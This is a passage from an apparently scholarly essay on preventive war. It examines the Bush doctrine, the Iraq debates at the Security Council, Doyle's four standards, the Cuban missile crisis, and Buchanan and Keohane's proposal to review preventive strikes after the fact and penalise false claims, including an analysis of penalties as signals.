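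The administration's central claim was that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing. Arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile government will give terrorists a weapon that kills a million people. The expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths, so a war that killed 5,000 people and was certain to remove the weapon might seem worth fighting. But if the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected toll is only 1,000, and the war kills five times as many people as it saves. An intelligence service is unlikely to be able to tell those two probabilities apart reliably. Milder measures also weaken the case for war. If sanctions alone would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a war could save at most another 2,000 lives.

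Wachter, in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, describes Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", under which even a 1 per cent chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction justified striking first. Cheney reportedly did not multiply the harm of an attack by its probability. Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty means counting a million deaths in the example instead of 10,000, which makes almost any war look worthwhile.

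### Why critics objected to the word "preemption"

The Bush administration promised to "act preemptively" to "forestall or prevent" hostile acts. In *Striking First* (2008), Doyle complains that Bush "elides" the distinction between preemption and prevention. *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, a report from the US military's news service, DVIDS, blurred the same distinction while explaining the new policy. It defined pre-emption as attacking a threat "before the threat materializes", which describes prevention, but gave as a classic case Israel's 1967 attack on an Egyptian army that was poised to strike, which is an example of preemption.

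The choice of word mattered because preemption was seen as more legitimate than prevention. An essay published by the Carnegie Council attributes this to stronger evidence that the adversary is bound to attack, and finds no moral difference in principle between preemptive and preventive war. It cites a study by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the war of 1967. A policy confined to true preemption would hardly ever apply. By calling its policy preemption, the administration claimed this greater legitimacy for wars in which the evidence of a coming attack would usually be weak.

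A strike is not always preventive in the objectionable sense just because the government does not know the time and place of the attack it fears. It may have intercepted orders for an attack and lack only the date, in which case some lawyers would accept that this was its last chance to act. Or it may know only that a hostile regime has a weapons laboratory. The problem is that the administration's wording covered both situations. *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* finds the strategy more conventional than Bush's speech at the West Point military academy that June, in which he seemed willing to treat mere possession of the weapons as grounds for war. Other officials continued to talk as they had before. Record (2003), a former Senate defence staffer, quotes Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage as saying that the "unrelenting drive" to possess such weapons made their use inevitable.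 This replaces evidence of an intention to attack with evidence of a capability, and Record noted that the administration did not reason the same way about North Korea, whose nuclear programme was further along.

Whichever way the administration defined its terms, it kept for itself the decision about when to use force. It promised better intelligence and close coordination with allies, but it did not say how strong the evidence had to be, and it said it would "not hesitate to act alone". It told other nations not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", but did not explain how anyone would recognise a pretext. Other governments could use the same doctrine against their own enemies, and Luban saw this danger in any general permission for preventive war. Wachter reports Doyle's argument that the doctrine could have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China just before they acquired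 nuclear weapons, and that if every state adopted it, it could lead to war between India and Pakistan or between China and Taiwan.

### Iraq before the Security Council

On the day the strategy went to Congress, PBS (2002) reported that the document would support the White House's campaign for possible military action to remove Saddam Hussein. Congress authorised force in October. Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School and one of the commentators in Doyle's book, thought this came too early. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Congress voted to enforce a resolution the Security Council had already passed. In 2002 Congress voted first, which Koh says left Bush with no incentive to bargain with the French or anyone else on the Council.

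Bush still went to the Security Council. On 8 November 2002 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". UN inspectors returned to Iraq later that month, after nearly four years away.

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Council. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs of what he said were chemical weapons sites being cleaned up before inspections. Citing defectors, he said Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. He estimated that it had stockpiled at least 100 tons of chemical agents. He also argued that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, though he admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes. Finally, he linked Iraq to al-Qaeda.

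Few governments have offered so much intelligence in public before a war, and Powell's audience included UN inspectors who could check some of it. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council that two of the satellite pictures had been taken several weeks apart and that the movements at the site might have been routine. His teams had by then carried out more than 400 inspections and found no weapons of mass destruction apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. On 7 March he said they had found no evidence of mobile weapons factories. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported the same day that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme, that the tubes had probably been for rockets, and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

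The inspectors did not clear Iraq. Blix complained that it had not accounted for chemical and biological agents it had once possessed, and that its cooperation had come late and under pressure. But he said the remaining work would take months rather than years. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution that would in effect have set a deadline of 17 March. President Jacques Chirac announced that France would vote against it. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March and blamed the threat of a French veto, but they were also well short of the nine votes needed to pass it, because only Bulgaria among the other twelve members openly supported them. The American-led invasion began three days later.

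Formally, the American and British governments relied on earlier Security Council resolutions rather than the Bush doctrine. As Koh pointed out, their legal opinions argued that these resolutions had revived. Resolution 678 had authorised force in 1990 to expel Iraq from Kuwait and restore peace in the area, and Resolution 687 had made the 1991 ceasefire conditional on Iraqi disarmament. Since the Council had found Iraq in material breach in Resolution 1441, they reasoned, the ceasefire no longer protected Iraq and the 1990 authorisation applied again. Opponents replied that the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire and only the Council could end it. Resolution 1441 also provided for the Council to meet again if Iraq failed to cooperate, which would have been an odd requirement if members could already attack.

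Koh described preemption's role as an "aura". Politicians used the threat to persuade the public, while lawyers relied on a narrower argument. A review confined to the formal legal case would deal mostly with the wording of old resolutions and might barely touch the claims about weapons that had won support for the war. The scheme of later review would therefore have to cover whatever a government told the public, whether or not its lawyers relied on it.

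Powell's presentation also shows the limits of advance justification. The Council heard the evidence, and heard the inspectors dispute parts of it, before the invasion, as advance justification is supposed to ensure. This may have helped keep the undecided members from voting for war. But the United States did not have to answer Blix and ElBaradei or wait for them to finish their inspections.

### The High-level Panel's five criteria

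After the invasion, Kofi Annan told the UN General Assembly that the doctrine challenged the principles on which world peace had rested. The panel he appointed said that all decisions on preventive force should stay with the Security Council, but thought the Council often decided badly. It proposed five questions for the Council to ask itself before authorising any use of force.

The first criterion, seriousness of threat, requires the threatened harm to be clear and grave enough to justify force at all. The second, proper purpose, requires the main aim to be stopping that threat, even if there are other motives. The third, last resort, requires the Council to have explored every non-military option and to have reasonable grounds for believing that none would succeed. The fourth, proportional means, limits the scale, duration and intensity of the action to the minimum necessary. The fifth,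 balance of consequences, requires the action to have a reasonable chance of success and to be unlikely to turn out worse than not acting.

A Council member who took these questions seriously in March 2003 would have had trouble voting for the invasion. The inspectors were asking for more months, so force was not yet the last resort. The war's purpose was also unclear. Koh lists shifting justifications for it, from weapons of mass destruction to humanitarian intervention to the promotion of democracy and regime change. The minimum force needed to disarm a country is much smaller than the force needed to replace its government.

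McMahan takes last resort to be a requirement of necessity, which preventive force can meet because a state may be able to avert a distant threat now but not later. He thinks some people misread the requirement as ruling out preventive force altogether, on the grounds that there is always time to try something else against a threat that is not imminent. The panel's wording is compatible with his view, since a state must have reasonable grounds to believe that other measures would fail but does not have to try each one first.

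The essay in The American Interest supports the criteria but argues that they would probably change few votes, because Council members with different interests will see different dangers and apply the same questions differently. A country with worldwide commitments, such as the United States, will tend to take new threats more seriously than one with few. This is probably right, but criteria can do some good even without agreement. If a government has to say which of the five tests a proposal fails, instead of simply voting no, others can check its answer. The Council was never required to answer these questions, however. Annan urged it to adopt the criteria, but the world leaders who met at the UN in September 2005 left them out of their declaration.

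The panel also offered little to a state whose request the Council rejects. It reasoned that if a threat is not imminent, there is by definition time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, after which the state can ask again. This assumes that the danger will not change in the meantime. The five governments that want to strike the data centre would object that the developers could finish the system and copy it elsewhere while the Council deliberated.

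### Doyle's four standards

Doyle thought Webster's formula from the *Caroline* affair was so strict that he could find only one case that came close to meeting it, the Netherlands' action on 8 December 1941 against an expected Japanese attack. He thought the Bush doctrine was much too loose. The Security Council had the legal power to prevent threats but used it unreliably and had no agreed standards for using it well. Doyle proposed four standards, meant both for the Council and for states that have to decide whether to act without it.

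Lethality is the harm to expect, chiefly in lives lost, if nobody removes the threat. Likelihood is the probability that the harm will happen. A dictator's possession of dangerous weapons is not enough to establish likelihood. In Columbia Law School's *When Is Preemptive Military Attack Permissible?* (2008), Doyle says "you need to find a will toward aggression", and he points to Stalin, whom the United States sensibly deterred and outlasted. Evidence of such a will includes hostile plans, active preparations, a record of aggression and a refusal to give guarantees.

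Legitimacy concerns the response, which must be expected to do more good than harm and must go no further than necessary. Those who choose it must have deliberated, with other states if possible. Legality depends on whether the threat comes from illegal conduct, such as harbouring terrorists in defiance of a Council resolution or building weapons in breach of a treaty, and on how far the response itself departs from the law. A blockade departs less than an invasion and occupation because it intrudes less on the country.

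Lethality and likelihood together measure the danger, much as in the calculation about the million deaths. Legitimacy limits what anyone may do about it, and legality strengthens or weakens the case for acting. Doyle gives no numbers or thresholds. He says the standards are "not a recipe" and hopes that decisions will build up into a body of examples for comparison with new cases. Koh, who disagreed with him on much else, liked this idea and wanted the Council to develop something like case law about what counts as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter.

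Because the standards have no thresholds, they are flexible but also hard to fail. A government that wants to attack can offset weak evidence of likelihood by stressing lethality, as the Bush administration did. In Doyle's scheme, the procedure is the main safeguard against this.

He explains the procedure with an imaginary case. The US president learns from reliable intelligence that a terrorist group has bought or is developing a nuclear weapon. The group has attacked American embassies and has announced that it will attack again, and the country that shelters it refuses to act. Because there is time, the president first asks Congress for authority to take the matter to the Security Council. At the Council, the president presents the evidence and argues that sanctions would not work, that a strike would be proportionate and that the host country is breaking the law. Ideally the Council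 agrees, and the host country, seeing that the world opposes it, arrests the group.

Suppose instead that a permanent member vetoes the strike, although the merits of the case and the Council's past decisions should have led it to agree. The president returns to Congress for a declaration of war and makes a last attempt to persuade the host country. He may order a strike only after taking these steps, and it must be designed to spare non-combatants. Afterwards he appoints a national commission to investigate what he did, the Council appoints an international one, and both put the facts on record. Doyle expects governments to behave more responsibly if they know these investigations will follow.

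An audience member at the Carnegie Council objected that the terrorists would disappear once the president had told the world about them. Doyle agreed that this could happen but thought public argument was worth the risk, because it reduces mistakes and gives the host country a chance to act. That risk is easier to accept when the target is a building than when it is something that can be moved, such as a bomb or a copy of an AI system.

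Doyle's final position on what a state may do alone is narrower than this example suggests. *Striking First* closes with his reply to critics, which Christopher Preble of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes in his review of the book. In it, Doyle says unilateral force in anticipation of an attack should not count as "preauthorized or legal" unless it meets the *Caroline* standard, and that all other requests should go to the Council. The two positions are compatible if the president in the example knowingly breaks the law and accepts judgment for it. Doyle described his scheme similarly at the debate, as a way of deciding when and how to break the law.

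### The standards applied to Cuba

Doyle's best-known test case is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy considered bombing the sites and invading the island, but instead ordered the navy to stop ships bringing in weapons. He called this a quarantine, but it was in effect a blockade, and Doyle notes that the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports or coasts.

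The missiles were clearly lethal, since they could have killed millions of Americans. The likelihood of their use is much more doubtful. The Soviet government had installed them secretly and lied about them, which suggested bad intentions. But it knew that firing them would bring its own destruction, and Doyle thought the United States had been right to rely on deterrence against Stalin.

The blockade does best on legitimacy. It was the mildest military option that Kennedy seriously considered, and he chose it after nearly a week of argument among his advisers. The Organization of American States endorsed it the day after he announced it, and his ambassador showed the photographs to the Security Council two days after that. But according to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go to war between one in three and even. A fair test of proportionality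 has to include that risk, some of which the blockade created.

Legality, however, counts against the blockade. Cuba had agreed to take the missiles, and no treaty forbade it. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, had not authorized Kennedy to impose a blockade. Asked at Columbia whether the president's actions had been illegal, Doyle said they had been, "but justifiable". He thinks an invasion would not have been justifiable.

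The verdict is reasonable, mostly because the response was so limited. Given the weak evidence that the Soviets would attack, the size of the possible disaster could justify stopping ships but not killing thousands of people. Doyle reached the opposite verdict on Iraq because sanctions were already working, so the invasion was unnecessary. In 2008 he also thought an attack on Iran would fail his test because the uncertainty was too great and the attack would do too much harm. He preferred narrow sanctions with multilateral approval.

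### The critics in the same volume

Koh accepted Doyle's standards for the Security Council but wanted a flat prohibition for states acting alone. He compared it to the rule that drivers must stop at red lights. A driver might run one to save a busload of children and plead necessity if prosecuted, but the law does not tell drivers in advance which red lights they may ignore, because they would find such cases everywhere. Koh expected the same of governments, so that if acting alone were allowed as a last resort, it would become the first. People also tend to return to obeying a rule sooner when they know they are breaking it.

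Koh argued from experience that officials could easily satisfy Doyle's standards. In 2000 he spent three days in meetings with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il, who made many threats. Koh said a clever lawyer could have used those threats to show that all four standards were met, because the weapons were lethal, the threats made an attack likely, self-protection was legitimate and someone could construct a legal argument, yet attacking North Korea on that basis would have been a terrible idea. He also rejected the comparison with Kosovo, because the United States had to persuade its NATO allies before it could bomb jointly with them, whereas a state that acts alone in self-defence has to persuade only itself.

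Doyle replied that a president who means to break the law should have to argue for it first, in Congress and at the Council, rather than decide in the Oval Office and explain himself afterwards. Koh's red-light analogy also assumes that the driver expects to face a court that can reject his excuse and punish him, and international affairs mostly lack such a court. In his book Doyle argues that relying on such excuses works badly between states, and one of Koh's own stories supports him. When Clinton administration officials asked whether they might be prosecuted for bombing Serbia, Koh told them that they could justify it afterwards and would not be convicted, though there might be "some hassle".

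Koh is right that nobody should approve unilateral strikes in advance, and Doyle is right that a government should have to make its case before it acts. These positions are compatible because a state can have a duty to argue its case beforehand even if no argument will make the strike legal. Doyle comes close to saying this in his final reply.

Richard Tuck, a Harvard political theorist who approached the question as a Hobbesian sceptic, shared Koh's suspicion. According to Preble's summary, Tuck thought Doyle was trying to leave room for states to act without the Council, and he wanted a tougher standard.

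McMahan proposed adding a fifth standard to Doyle's four, the liability of the people who would be attacked. He argues that liability comes in degrees and that this affects proportionality. Soldiers who joined the army of a dictatorship with a recent history of invading its neighbours had reason to expect that their leaders would plot aggression, while soldiers who joined the army of a peaceful democracy did not. A threat just serious enough to justify attacking the dictatorship's army would not justify attacking the democracy's. Doyle's four standards do not account for this difference.

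He adds that the cases Doyle uses to test the standards are not really preventive wars. They include sanctions on South Africa, the blockade of Cuba and Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. None of them involved deliberately targeting people who were plainly not liable. Doyle does defend one full-scale war, Israel's in 1967, but most writers regard that as preemptive. So the standards have not yet been tested on what would be their hardest case, a war that kills large numbers of soldiers in their barracks.

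Preble thinks the three commentators generally assume that preventive force will work at a tolerable cost, even though Iraq and, to a lesser extent, Afghanistan gave them reason to doubt it. He also faults the book for neglecting Congress, a criticism that Doyle's remarks at the Carnegie Council partly address.

The investigations Doyle would require after an attack are his main addition to existing practice and the least developed part of his scheme. The president appoints the national commission himself, and an attacker with a permanent seat on the Security Council could try to veto the international one. Doyle specifies no consequence beyond damage to the president's reputation if both commissions find that the president misled everyone. Buchanan and Keohane's definition of accountability requires a penalty, and their own proposal includes one.

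## The Buchanan and Keohane scheme, step by step

Under the scheme in *The Preventive Use of Force*, a government can lose money and power if the case it made for a preventive war turns out to be false. So can a government that argued against the war, if the case turns out to be true. Neither the High-level Panel nor Doyle proposed penalties like these.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote when governments worried mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so suppose the five governments fear a germ weapons plant instead of a data centre. They believe the country where it stands, the host, is growing anthrax there and plans to release it in a neighbour's capital within two years. The five want to bomb the plant, and one of them has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

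### The arrangements they rejected

Buchanan and Keohane criticise four other positions: the ban on preventive war in modern just war theory, the Bush doctrine, existing law and the "National Interest" view. The last holds that leaders' supreme moral duty is to serve their own country, so the five should bomb the plant if doing so serves their national interests.

Buchanan and Keohane thought existing law was both too strict and too loose, according to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta 2018), a critical study of their proposal and Doyle's. It is too strict because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a justified strike for reasons unrelated to its merits. It is too loose because the states that propose a war and the members that vote for it face almost no accountability once the Council has approved it.

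Abolishing the veto would fix only the Security Council's strictness, and Buchanan and Keohane call the thinking behind the veto wise. They would instead add a review with penalties to the Council's procedure and let states that the Council blocks make their case to a coalition of democracies.

| Arrangement | Who decides on a preventive strike | Who answers for false claims | Main weakness, on their view |
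|---|---|---|---|
| Just war ban | Nobody may strike | Nobody needs to | Forbids even a strike that would stop a planned massacre |
| National interest | Each state | Nobody | Ignores the rights of foreigners |
| Bush doctrine | Each state | Nobody | Each state judges its own case |
| Existing law | The Council, subject to the veto | Nobody | Both too strict and too loose |
| Council with review and penalties | The Council, subject to the veto | Supporters and opponents of the strike | One veto can still block a justified strike |
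| The same, with a democratic coalition as fallback | The Council, or the coalition if the Council blocks the strike | Supporters and opponents of the strike | They prefer this one |

The legal philosopher Lars Vinx objects to this way of comparing rules. In *Institutionalizing the Just War*, a comment on a later essay in which Buchanan took the same approach, he argues that Buchanan treats the ban on preventive war as a mere safeguard against miscalculation and manipulation, as though states had no law between them and were choosing rules for the first time. But the ban is already law, and in Vinx's view it is a constitutional principle of a society of equal states. If he is right, a scheme that prevented every mistaken war could still do damage by giving some states power over others. This objection has little force against the Council's part of the scheme, because the Charter already lets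 the Council authorise preventive force, but much more against the coalition. Buchanan (2018) kept to the institutional approach in a book of revised essays, also titled *Institutionalizing the Just War*, on the grounds that abstract moral norms give too little guidance on the real problems of war.

### From the contract to the vote

The five first sign a contract with what *The Preventive Use of Force* calls "a diverse body of states", binding themselves to the review and its penalties. They cannot get authorisation without the contract. The other parties need to be diverse because close allies could forgive one another. At least some of the other parties should be on reasonable terms with the host or have no stake in the matter.

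The five then take their evidence to the Security Council. According to Banta, they have to meet the usual criteria for a just war and show that someone is planning a wrongful act that would bring "sudden" and "massive violations of human rights". Besides showing that the plant exists, they would have to explain what it makes, what the host's government means to do with the product, why sanctions would fail, and how many people the bombs and any escaping spores would kill.

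The five need to make specific claims so that the later review can check them. If they say that one building holds six fermenters and that its staff have been filling warheads since March, inspectors can look for the fermenters and the warheads. Nobody could prove the five wrong if they said only that the host endangers the region.

Council members who oppose the strike can question all this, but they have to be careful too, because the review will also cover the accuracy of what they said. If a member insists that the plant makes cattle vaccine, somebody may later check. Under present practice, a government can call another's intelligence a fabrication and face no penalty if the intelligence proves accurate.

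Buchanan later wrote that he expected this stage to produce more principled argument and less bluffing. States may also restrain themselves for fear of setting a precedent. Buchanan and Keohane point to the World Trade Organization, where governments avoid defending their trade barriers with arguments that other governments could later use to defend theirs. Similarly, if one of the five argued that a 20 per cent chance of attack justified bombing, its rivals could cite that figure against it for decades.

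Arguing the case in public warns the host, as it would under Doyle's procedure, but waiting also has some value. Buchanan and Keohane observe that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then the threat was harder to remove. The scheme leaves this trade-off in place and pushes governments to act later, when they know more but have fewer good options.

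If the Council authorises the strike, the five may lawfully bomb the plant, but they don't have to. Buchanan and Keohane note that their moral argument seems to make preventing massive violations of human rights a duty as well as a permission, but they leave the duty out because they want a proposal that governments might accept. If a permanent member vetoes the strike, the five can go to the democratic coalition, which would have its own rules for advance justification and later review.

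### What the commission has to find out

Suppose the Council approves and the five destroy the plant. An impartial commission then goes to the host's territory, examines the site and the intelligence, and reports on whether the claims of the five were true and whether they were reasonable to make. It also judges whether the force they used was proportionate.

A commission that checked only whether a claim was true would punish honest mistakes and reward forgery. The host's ruler may have ordered fake warheads and coded messages about anthrax to frighten his neighbours, and any competent intelligence service would have believed him. Or the anthrax may have been there, but one of the five had forged its best document or relied on an informant it knew to be a liar. Buchanan and Keohane tested the case for invading Iraq for both truth and reasonableness. They wrote that, nine months after the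 invasion, it could be argued that the United States had failed to show either that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or that there had been good reason to believe it did.

Buchanan and Keohane do not ask the commission whether the target was liable to attack, the question Lee pressed in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*.

A practical objection to any such commission is that a successful strike destroys the evidence. How serious this is depends on the target. Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades, so samples from the ruins might show what the plant was making. To establish that the host planned to attack its neighbour, the commission needs documents and witnesses, and after an air raid the host's government controls both. That government could refuse to let the commission in, or clean the site before allowing a visit. After an invasion, the invader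 controls the site and could plant evidence if it found none.

The five could reduce the problem by giving the commission their intelligence before the strike, along with a sealed list of what inspectors should find and where. They then couldn't change their claims afterward to match what was found. This helps with claims about physical things such as fermenters and warheads, but does little for claims about intentions, which are usually the weakest part of a preventive case.

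### Penalties for being wrong

If the report finds against the five, they owe compensation. If they had invaded instead of bombing, they would also face severe limits on their power to make decisions for the country they occupied. Buchanan and Keohane would still hold them to an occupier's duties under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 and other international law, such as keeping order and making sure that people have food and medical care.

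This sanction addresses a motive that compensation may not. A government that wants a neighbour's oilfields might accept a large fine as the price of getting them. It has less reason to invade if an unfavourable report would make it give up control of the oil ministry. But somebody else would then have to run the country, and outsiders would find it hard to overrule the invading army while it was still there.

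If the report vindicates the five, the states that opposed them face the penalties. On Banta's account, attackers whose claims hold up and who used proportionate force have done a "public service for the world". States that did not help might have to pay for reconstruction or take responsibility for keeping the peace afterwards. Buchanan and Keohane compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to carry arms but must accept equivalent burdens and risks, for example as medics.

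This part of the scheme looks unfair to Council members that honestly doubt the case for a strike. Suppose the evidence gives the claim about the plant a 30 per cent chance of being true. A member that votes against the strike is surely right to do so. But if the scheme penalises every opponent of a strike that proves warranted, that member faces a 30 per cent chance of a penalty for a sensible vote.

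The finding on reasonableness and the rule that the review tests what states said both offer a solution. If the anthrax turns up later, a member who said that the photographs were not proof was still correct, while a member who claimed to know that the plant made vaccine was wrong. Only the second deserves a penalty in the ordinary sense. The first might still owe a contribution, because its citizens are safer thanks to an operation that others paid for. The comparison with conscientious objectors supports such a contribution much better than it supports a fine. A contribution also fits better with the decision not to make preventive force a duty, since a state that was free to stay out did nothing wrong by doing so.

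Opponents could also avoid the penalty by abstaining. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so seven abstentions can defeat it. If only members that speak and vote against a strike risk a penalty, members with doubts will abstain and say as little as possible, and the Council will lose the questioning that advance justification depends on. The penalty would have to apply to abstainers as well, or only to false statements and not to votes.

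Another gap is that opponents who succeed in blocking a strike may never face a review. If the veto holds and nobody bombs the plant, there is no strike to examine, and the host is unlikely to invite inspectors to check what it was doing. The philosopher Cécile Fabre would close this gap by subjecting failures to intervene to later review. She proposes this in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts* (2024), an essay on when outsiders may join a war between two other states. Her scheme differs from Buchanan and Keohane's in two other ways. Only the Security Council could authorise force, with no coalition as a fallback, and a separate body would judge whether force was warranted. A Council member could still block a strike, but would have to do so despite a published finding that force was justified.

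### Making the penalties stick

The strongest states might promise to pay compensation if a review went against them, then not pay. Buchanan and Keohane would therefore have them place assets in escrow before the war, so that a third party already holds the money when the commission reports. Their model is the 1981 settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis and set up a tribunal for claims between the United States and Iran. As part of that settlement, a billion dollars of Iranian money went into a special account to pay the tribunal's awards to Americans.

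The precedent shows that escrow can work between bitter enemies. But the United States had frozen Iran's assets during the crisis and released them as part of a bargain. Nobody holds the assets of the five governments, so they would have to hand over the money themselves, to a body they could not control, while also paying for a military operation.

A permanent member that had taken part in the strike could also use its veto to block the commission's report. Buchanan and Keohane borrow a solution from *Inspections and Their Enforcement* (2002), by the international lawyer Thomas Franck. Franck was writing about weapons inspections in Iraq, and wanted a way to enforce them without letting anyone who claimed that Iraq was in breach do so. He noted that under Article 27(2) of the UN Charter, the Council decides "procedural matters" by any nine votes, with no veto. Buchanan and Keohane would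 have the Council agree, before the war, that votes on the commission's members, its report and any penalties all count as procedural.

But a permanent member can still block the arrangement while the Council is designing it, though not once it is running, because, as Franck explains, the permanent members declared in 1945 that the decision whether a matter is procedural is itself subject to the veto. A veto by the member that wants to bomb the plant is not a serious obstacle, because the other members can refuse to authorise the strike until that member accepts the arrangement.

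The device works much less well against the strike's opponents. A permanent member that is friendly with the host wants nothing from the Council, so it has no reason to give up its veto over a report that might condemn it. It can keep that veto by voting against both the strike and the proposal to treat the review as procedural. The only remedy would be a standing agreement covering all future cases, reached before any permanent member knew which side of the next dispute it would be on. Calling a demand for compensation "procedural" also stretches the meaning of the word a good deal, and a government facing a large bill would object on that ground.

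### Review as a signal of confidence

Governments that want to use preventive force usually know things they won't reveal, so others have to guess how good the governments' case is. Buchanan and Keohane cite George Akerlof's *The Market for Lemons* (1970), a famous economics paper on this type of problem.

Akerlof's example was the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Sellers know which they have, but buyers don't, so no sensible buyer offers more than the average of $7,000. The owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and once buyers realise this they offer $4,000. A warranty can restore the trade in sound cars because it costs a seller little to offer on a sound car and a lot on a lemon.

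In the case of preventive war, the state that wants to strike is the seller and the Council is the buyer. Suppose half the states that ask for authorisation are 90 per cent sure of their claims, the other half are 50 per cent sure, and these estimates are accurate. If the Council can't tell the two groups apart, it should give every claim a 70 per cent chance of being true. If its members want at least 80 per cent before they vote for a war, they will refuse everyone, including the states with excellent evidence.

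A penalty can act as the warranty. If a state believes its claim with probability *p* and will owe a penalty *F* if the claim fails, its expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*F*. This is 0.1*F* for a state that is 90 per cent sure and 0.5*F*, five times as much, for one that is 50 per cent sure. A state that accepts review therefore gives others some reason to think it believes its claim.

How much reason depends on the size of the penalty and on what a state gains by signing. Shared costs are part of the gain. Buchanan and Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the Gulf War of 1991, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80 per cent of the cost of the Iraq war, which it had not. On those proportions, a war that costs $50 billion would cost the attacker $10 billion with the Council's approval and $40 billion without it, so approval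 would be worth $30 billion. (This probably overstates it. In 1991 Iraq had just swallowed Kuwait, and rich countries nearby had their own reasons to pay.)

| Penalty if the claim fails | Expected penalty, 90% sure | Expected penalty, 50% sure | Who signs for a gain of $30bn | What signing tells the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $2bn | $10bn | Both | Nothing: the claim is still 70% likely |
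| $100bn | $10bn | $50bn | Only the 90% state | The claim is 90% likely |
| $400bn | $40bn | $200bn | Neither | Nothing, since nobody signs |

The signal works only if the penalty is between $60 billion and $300 billion. A doubtful state can afford to sign if the penalty is lower, and even a confident state can't if it is higher. The range is wide, but even $60 billion is an enormous sum to hold in escrow.

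The calculation also assumes that states will certainly have to pay. If a doubtful state thinks there is only a one in five chance that anyone will collect the $100 billion, its expected penalty falls from $50 billion to $10 billion, and it signs too. The best argument for escrow is that it makes payment more certain. It does less to hold leaders responsible, because a penalty that arrives four years after they choose a war may come out of a successor's budget.

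A doubtful state may also want something else from the war. Suppose control of the host's oil is worth another $40 billion to it. Its total gain is then $70 billion, so it signs despite an expected penalty of $50 billion. The limits on an unjustified occupier would reduce this incentive. If the state keeps control of the oil only when its claims hold up, and it thinks the odds of that are even, the oil's expected value falls to $20 billion. Its total expected gain is then $50 billion, which no longer exceeds the expected penalty.

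The loss of evidence in a strike matters so much because it can lead the commission to make mistakes, which weaken the signal. If the commission reaches the wrong verdict three times in ten, the confident state's chance of a penalty rises from 10 per cent to 34 per cent (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), while the doubtful state's stays at 50 per cent. With a penalty of $100 billion, the confident state's expected loss is now $34 billion, more than the $30 billion it stands to gain. It therefore stays out of the scheme, even though the scheme is supposed to attract states like it.

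Overconfidence is more dangerous than any of this. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure of claims that prove true only half the time. They expect to pay a penalty of $10 billion on average, so they sign willingly, but the true average is $50 billion. The Council takes the signature as evidence of a strong case and raises its estimate to 90 per cent when it should have lowered it to 50. The scheme then makes a mistaken war more likely than if the Council had ignored the signature.

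Iraq may have been a case of this kind. If the Bush administration believed what Powell told the Council about Iraq's weapons, the threat of a penalty might have led it to drop the weaker claims, such as the one about the aluminium tubes, but it would hardly have stopped the invasion. Accepting review is evidence that a government is sincere, but the Council would still need its own inspectors to find out whether the government was right. Penalties might do more over time, if intelligence services that had cost their governments $100 billion became more careful. But preventive wars are rare, so the services would have few chances to learn.

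### Whether powerful states would join

The scheme matters only if the states most able to fight preventive wars sign the contract. According to Banta, Buchanan argues that powerful states have a strong incentive to accept the rules because they need credibility and allies. Weaker states would join to gain some control over the powerful ones. Banta remarks that this may seem farcical, but adds that Buchanan thinks his critics are speculating just as much when they predict that the scheme would lead to too many wars.

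The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports both sides. The Bush administration wanted the Security Council's approval badly enough to send Powell there and seek a second resolution, but it invaded without one. The incentive Buchanan describes exists, but it was too weak to stop a government that had decided to invade. It might be stronger for a middle power that could not fight without allies.

Tuck, the Hobbesian critic of Doyle, thought the difficulty was more fundamental. He argued that a body able to bind powerful states would have to come close to a "world sovereign", and that without sovereign authority its discussions would not limit their participants. This seems too strong. States accept rulings against themselves in trade disputes without a world sovereign, because they want to keep the benefits of the system. But those disputes concern tariffs and subsidies, and they recur, so a government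 that loses one case can hope to win the next. A government that believes its cities are in danger has less reason to care about its standing in future cases.

Buchanan and Keohane did not expect the change to be easy. *The Preventive Use of Force* cites chapter six of *The Prince*, where Machiavelli warns that anyone who introduces new institutions makes enemies of all who did well under the old ones and gets only lukewarm support from those who might do well under the new. The Council's permanent members belong to the first group because they have done very well under the existing institutions.

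The scheme could still be useful if only some states joined. Banta reports that Shue, though otherwise critical, thought such a mechanism would do much to break the cycle in which rivals consider a surprise attack because they fear one. A state that has promised to argue its case in public for weeks before it strikes is less frightening to its neighbours. This works only if the promise holds in a crisis, and Shue admitted that the mechanism's likely effects needed much more discussion.

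### What an attacker owes after the war

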